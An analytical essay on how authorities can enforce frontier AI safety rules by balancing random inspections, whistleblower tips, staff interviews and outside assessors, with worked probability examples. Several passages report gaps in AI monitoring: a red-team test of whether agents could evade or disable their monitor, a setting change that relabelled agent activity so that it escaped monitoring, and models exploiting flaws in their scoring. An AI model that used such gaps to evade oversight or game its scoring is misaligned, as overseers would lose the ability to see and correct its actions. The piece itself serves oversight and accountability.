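An authority with a limited budget has to divide it between looking for unreported violations and following up reports. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, call the first monitoring and the second investigation. An authority can adjust its investigations to the severity of an offence, because a report gives some idea of how serious the offence is, but it cannot do this with monitoring, which takes place before it knows about the offence.

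If people report some kinds of offence too rarely, or if investigations cost too much, the authority has to monitor as well as investigate. Mookherjee and Png conclude that it should then deter smaller offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity, and larger offences by setting the maximum fine and varying how often it investigates.

As a simplified example, suppose monitoring catches 10 percent of all violations and the maximum fine is $50 million. With monitoring alone, the expected fine is at most $5 million. A fine of just over $10 million is enough to deter a violation worth $1 million to the company, so the authority need not investigate reports of it. To deter violations worth $20 million, the authority must detect more than 40 percent of them even with the maximum fine, so investigations must catch more than a third of those that monitoring misses.

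The authority could also impose the maximum fine for small violations, but a lab that had skipped one test would then have little more to lose by skipping the rest.

This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small on its own to deter a violation worth more than that, no matter how the authority divides its budget. Severity is also hard to judge from a tip about a missing test, because the test would have shown how dangerous the model was. The authority would do better to treat such a tip as serious until inspectors have run the test themselves.

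### Forty projects and ten visits

Suppose a developer has forty projects, two of which each contain a hidden violation. Inspectors can visit ten projects, and each visit to a project with a violation has a 0.8 probability of finding it. When inspectors have tips, they visit the eight projects named and choose the other two at random. The table shows how many violations they find on average.

| Information from insiders | Violations found on average |
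|---|---|
| No tips; ten random visits | 0.4 |
| Tips name eight projects, including both violations | 1.6 |
| Tips name eight projects, including one violation | 0.85 |
| Tips name eight projects, including neither violation | 0.1 |

Tips can be very useful even when most of them are wrong. In the second case, six of the eight named projects have no violations, yet the inspectors find four times as many violations as they would without tips. But tips that are no better than guesses don't help, and tips that point away from the violations make inspections less effective than random ones. A manager who wanted to protect a project could arrange for several false tips about others, which is a reason to sort tips before sending out inspectors.

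In the third case, the inspectors have a 0.8 chance of finding the reported violation, and the two random visits give them a 0.05 chance (0.8 × 2/32) of finding the unreported one. If they used those two visits to return to named projects instead, their chance of finding the reported violation would rise by about 0.04, since a second visit helps only if the first one missed something, and they would have no chance of finding the unreported one. Keeping two visits random therefore doesn't lower the expected number of violations found in this case.

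Each visit moved from a named project to a randomly chosen one lowers the average by 0.075. Random visits may still be worthwhile, because without them a team whose members are all loyal, or all frightened, would know that no inspector was coming. They also help an authority interpret an absence of tips, which could mean that nothing is wrong or that managers have intimidated the staff. Repeated violations at projects nobody had named would suggest intimidation.

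Random visits also protect whistleblowers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone on a project sends a tip, and a tip always brings a visit. If inspectors come only after tips, a manager who sees them arrive knows that somebody talked. If they also visit a random quarter of the projects nobody has reported, the chance that a visit followed a tip is only 31 percent (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25)). The manager can also no longer credibly threaten to punish the team whenever an inspector appears, because that would often mean punishing people who had kept quiet.

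### How inspectors and employees can meet

Interviews are probably useful even where few people send tips, because employees only have to answer honestly rather than come forward on their own. An employee who has been waiting for a colleague to report a problem has to decide what to say once an inspector asks about it directly.

Outside assessors already interview staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test, in July and August 2026, of whether OpenAI's agents could evade or disable the system that monitors them. Rein and Kaufman read internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

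Staff in technical interviews may also bring up other subjects. Charnock and colleagues count this as a drawback for the developer, because employees may reveal sensitive information or concerns they have not raised with management. Hearing those concerns is a large part of the interviews' benefit to an authority.

An interview is private only if no manager or company lawyer attends and the choice of interviewees does not expose anyone. In the example of the two-month training run, thirty people work on the project and five know about the tests. Interviewing all thirty for half an hour each would take 15 hours and single out nobody. If inspectors had less time, they could pick ten people at random and have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of the five.

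Employees also need a way to contact inspectors themselves. Apollo Research's assessors at OpenAI must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with an employee it has not approved. California's whistleblower laws do not protect employees who talk to private assessors. Legislators could add qualified assessors to the list of people who may receive protected reports. Until then, a developer could promise in its contract with an assessor not to punish employees for talking to the assessor, though employees might find that promise hard to enforce.

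Assessors may need protection as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements between developers and assessors should preserve any whistleblowing rights assessors have. They warn that a developer may ask to be notified of a disclosure and to review it first, which could delay the disclosure or discourage the assessor from making it.

Assessors should also have a duty to pass on what they hear. A team testing a model for hacking ability might learn from an engineer that too many people can copy the model's weights. The team could easily let the matter drop, because it is outside the team's scope and they may want the company to invite them back. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones to the government if other mechanisms fail. They say METR's public report on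 its first embedded assessment at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this, although the company acted quickly on some serious findings.

Such a duty could make some employees more guarded, since a person who only wants to explain how a system works may not want to start an investigation. Assessors can reduce this problem by explaining the duty before an interview and leaving out the employee's name unless the employee agrees to its use. An authority that passes a tip to inspectors should also protect the source, for example by having the inspectors request test records for every training run that spring instead of only the run in the tip.

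### May assessors publish what employees tell them?

In OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

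The best argument for the rule is that employees can be wrong, and a public report that repeated their mistake would be hard to correct. Employees may also reveal technical secrets in conversation. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays that worries about trade secrets led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over evaluators' publications. The rule might even help employees speak freely, because a published remark that only three people could have made would put all three under suspicion.

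As Apollo describes it, the rule restricts only publication. If an engineer mentions a missing test, Apollo can still ask for the logs and publish what they show. Inspectors should likewise treat any tip as a reason to look for evidence.

The rule works badly when the only evidence is what people remember. Suppose a manager tells a team in a meeting to postpone a test. Apollo could publish that instruction only if OpenAI attested to its own misconduct. If OpenAI declined, readers might learn little more than that Apollo had been unable to confirm something.

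Asking for an attestation also puts the employee at risk. Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it wanted confirmed, and if only five people knew about the instruction, the company could try to guess who had talked. Staff who foresee this may say nothing, especially at a company that dismissed three safety researchers in October.

How much the rule matters therefore depends on how much Apollo can check for itself. It cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and its access may be narrower than it expected. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will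 often be unable to verify independently what employees tell it.

Requiring corroboration is reasonable, but the company under inspection should not be the only other source of it. Matching accounts from two employees on different teams could also count, with the wording kept general enough to hide their identities. Inspectors could send unconfirmed claims to the board and a regulator without publishing them. METR has already published an employee's words in another assessment, a report on AI agents inside four companies that Charnock and colleagues cite. It quotes an unnamed Anthropic employee on how the company stops models from exploiting flaws in their scoring. That remark did not embarrass Anthropic, so it does not show how a company would react to an embarrassing one.

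### Which channel should come first

One argument for putting insiders' reports first is that a tip may concern anything, including a project the company has never declared. Such a project could matter even if it used few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, but the people using them know where they are.

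Advocates of audits answer that insiders can report only what they have noticed. During METR's first embedded assessment, the assessor found that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it escaped the monitoring entirely. This was one of several weaknesses the company had not known about, so no tip could have revealed it. Audits also do not require anyone to risk their career. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

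A company that polices itself sees its own systems first and can stop a training run without waiting for an outsider to understand it or having to share its secrets. Companies' own monitoring detected four of the ten events in the table of AI incidents first, more than insiders or outside assessors did. But OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' message board in May, and the hacking tests still resumed in July. Any system needs self-policing because outsiders cannot watch everything, but it offers little protection when the people in charge misjudge a warning or don't want to hear it.

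Some proposals combine several channels so that each can catch what the others miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers that countries could use to check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
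- sensors that measure such things as a data centre's power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The layers have to establish whether a country is using its declared chips as it claims and whether it has any undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues think that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, so verification could still work if one layer failed. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. The three that rely on hardware still have unsolved technical problems, and countries could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

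The value of six layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 88 percent (1 − 0.7^6). But a government that keeps its staff loyal or afraid may defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies at once. If those three always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 76 percent (1 − 0.7^4). Without the three hardware layers, it would be 30 percent. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing is, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

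One of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue combines inspections with reports from insiders. A high-risk organisation would have to submit regular statements from several employees in different divisions, perhaps five or more, that no prohibited research was going on. An employee who might otherwise have kept quiet about such research would have to sign a false statement or refuse to sign, and a refusal would give inspectors a reason to visit. The organisation should not be able to choose the signatories, because it would pick people who knew nothing about the research.

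Scher also warns that inspections may go unused if someone has to request them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but demanding one means making a public accusation and risking embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. An AI authority could avoid this problem by letting its own staff decide which tips justify a visit and by mixing those visits with random ones.

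Either channel can become an excuse for neglecting the other. A company that hosts assessors may tell its staff that they no longer need to take concerns outside, or employees may reach that conclusion themselves. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, people motivated only by conscience spoke up less when somebody else could do it, and an on-site assessor could be that somebody else. In the forty-project example, suppose the only witness to one of the two violations stayed quiet because assessors were present. Tips would then name seven projects, the inspectors would choose the other three at random, and they would find about 0.87 violations on average instead of 1.6.

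Legislators can also make the opposite mistake of passing a whistleblower law and treating outside audits as unnecessary. California weakened both when it dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 and narrowed who could report a lawful danger. Illinois has gone further towards combining them. Charnock and colleagues note that its frontier AI law requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, and the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger. But the developer hires its own auditor, and a yearly audit would usually come too late to stop a two-month training run.

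An authority could avoid neglecting either tips or inspections by giving each its own budget and comparing their results. If random visits keep finding violations that nobody reported, employees are probably afraid to report them or do not know where to do so. If tips keep exposing violations at projects that inspectors have just cleared, the inspectors need better access or more skill.
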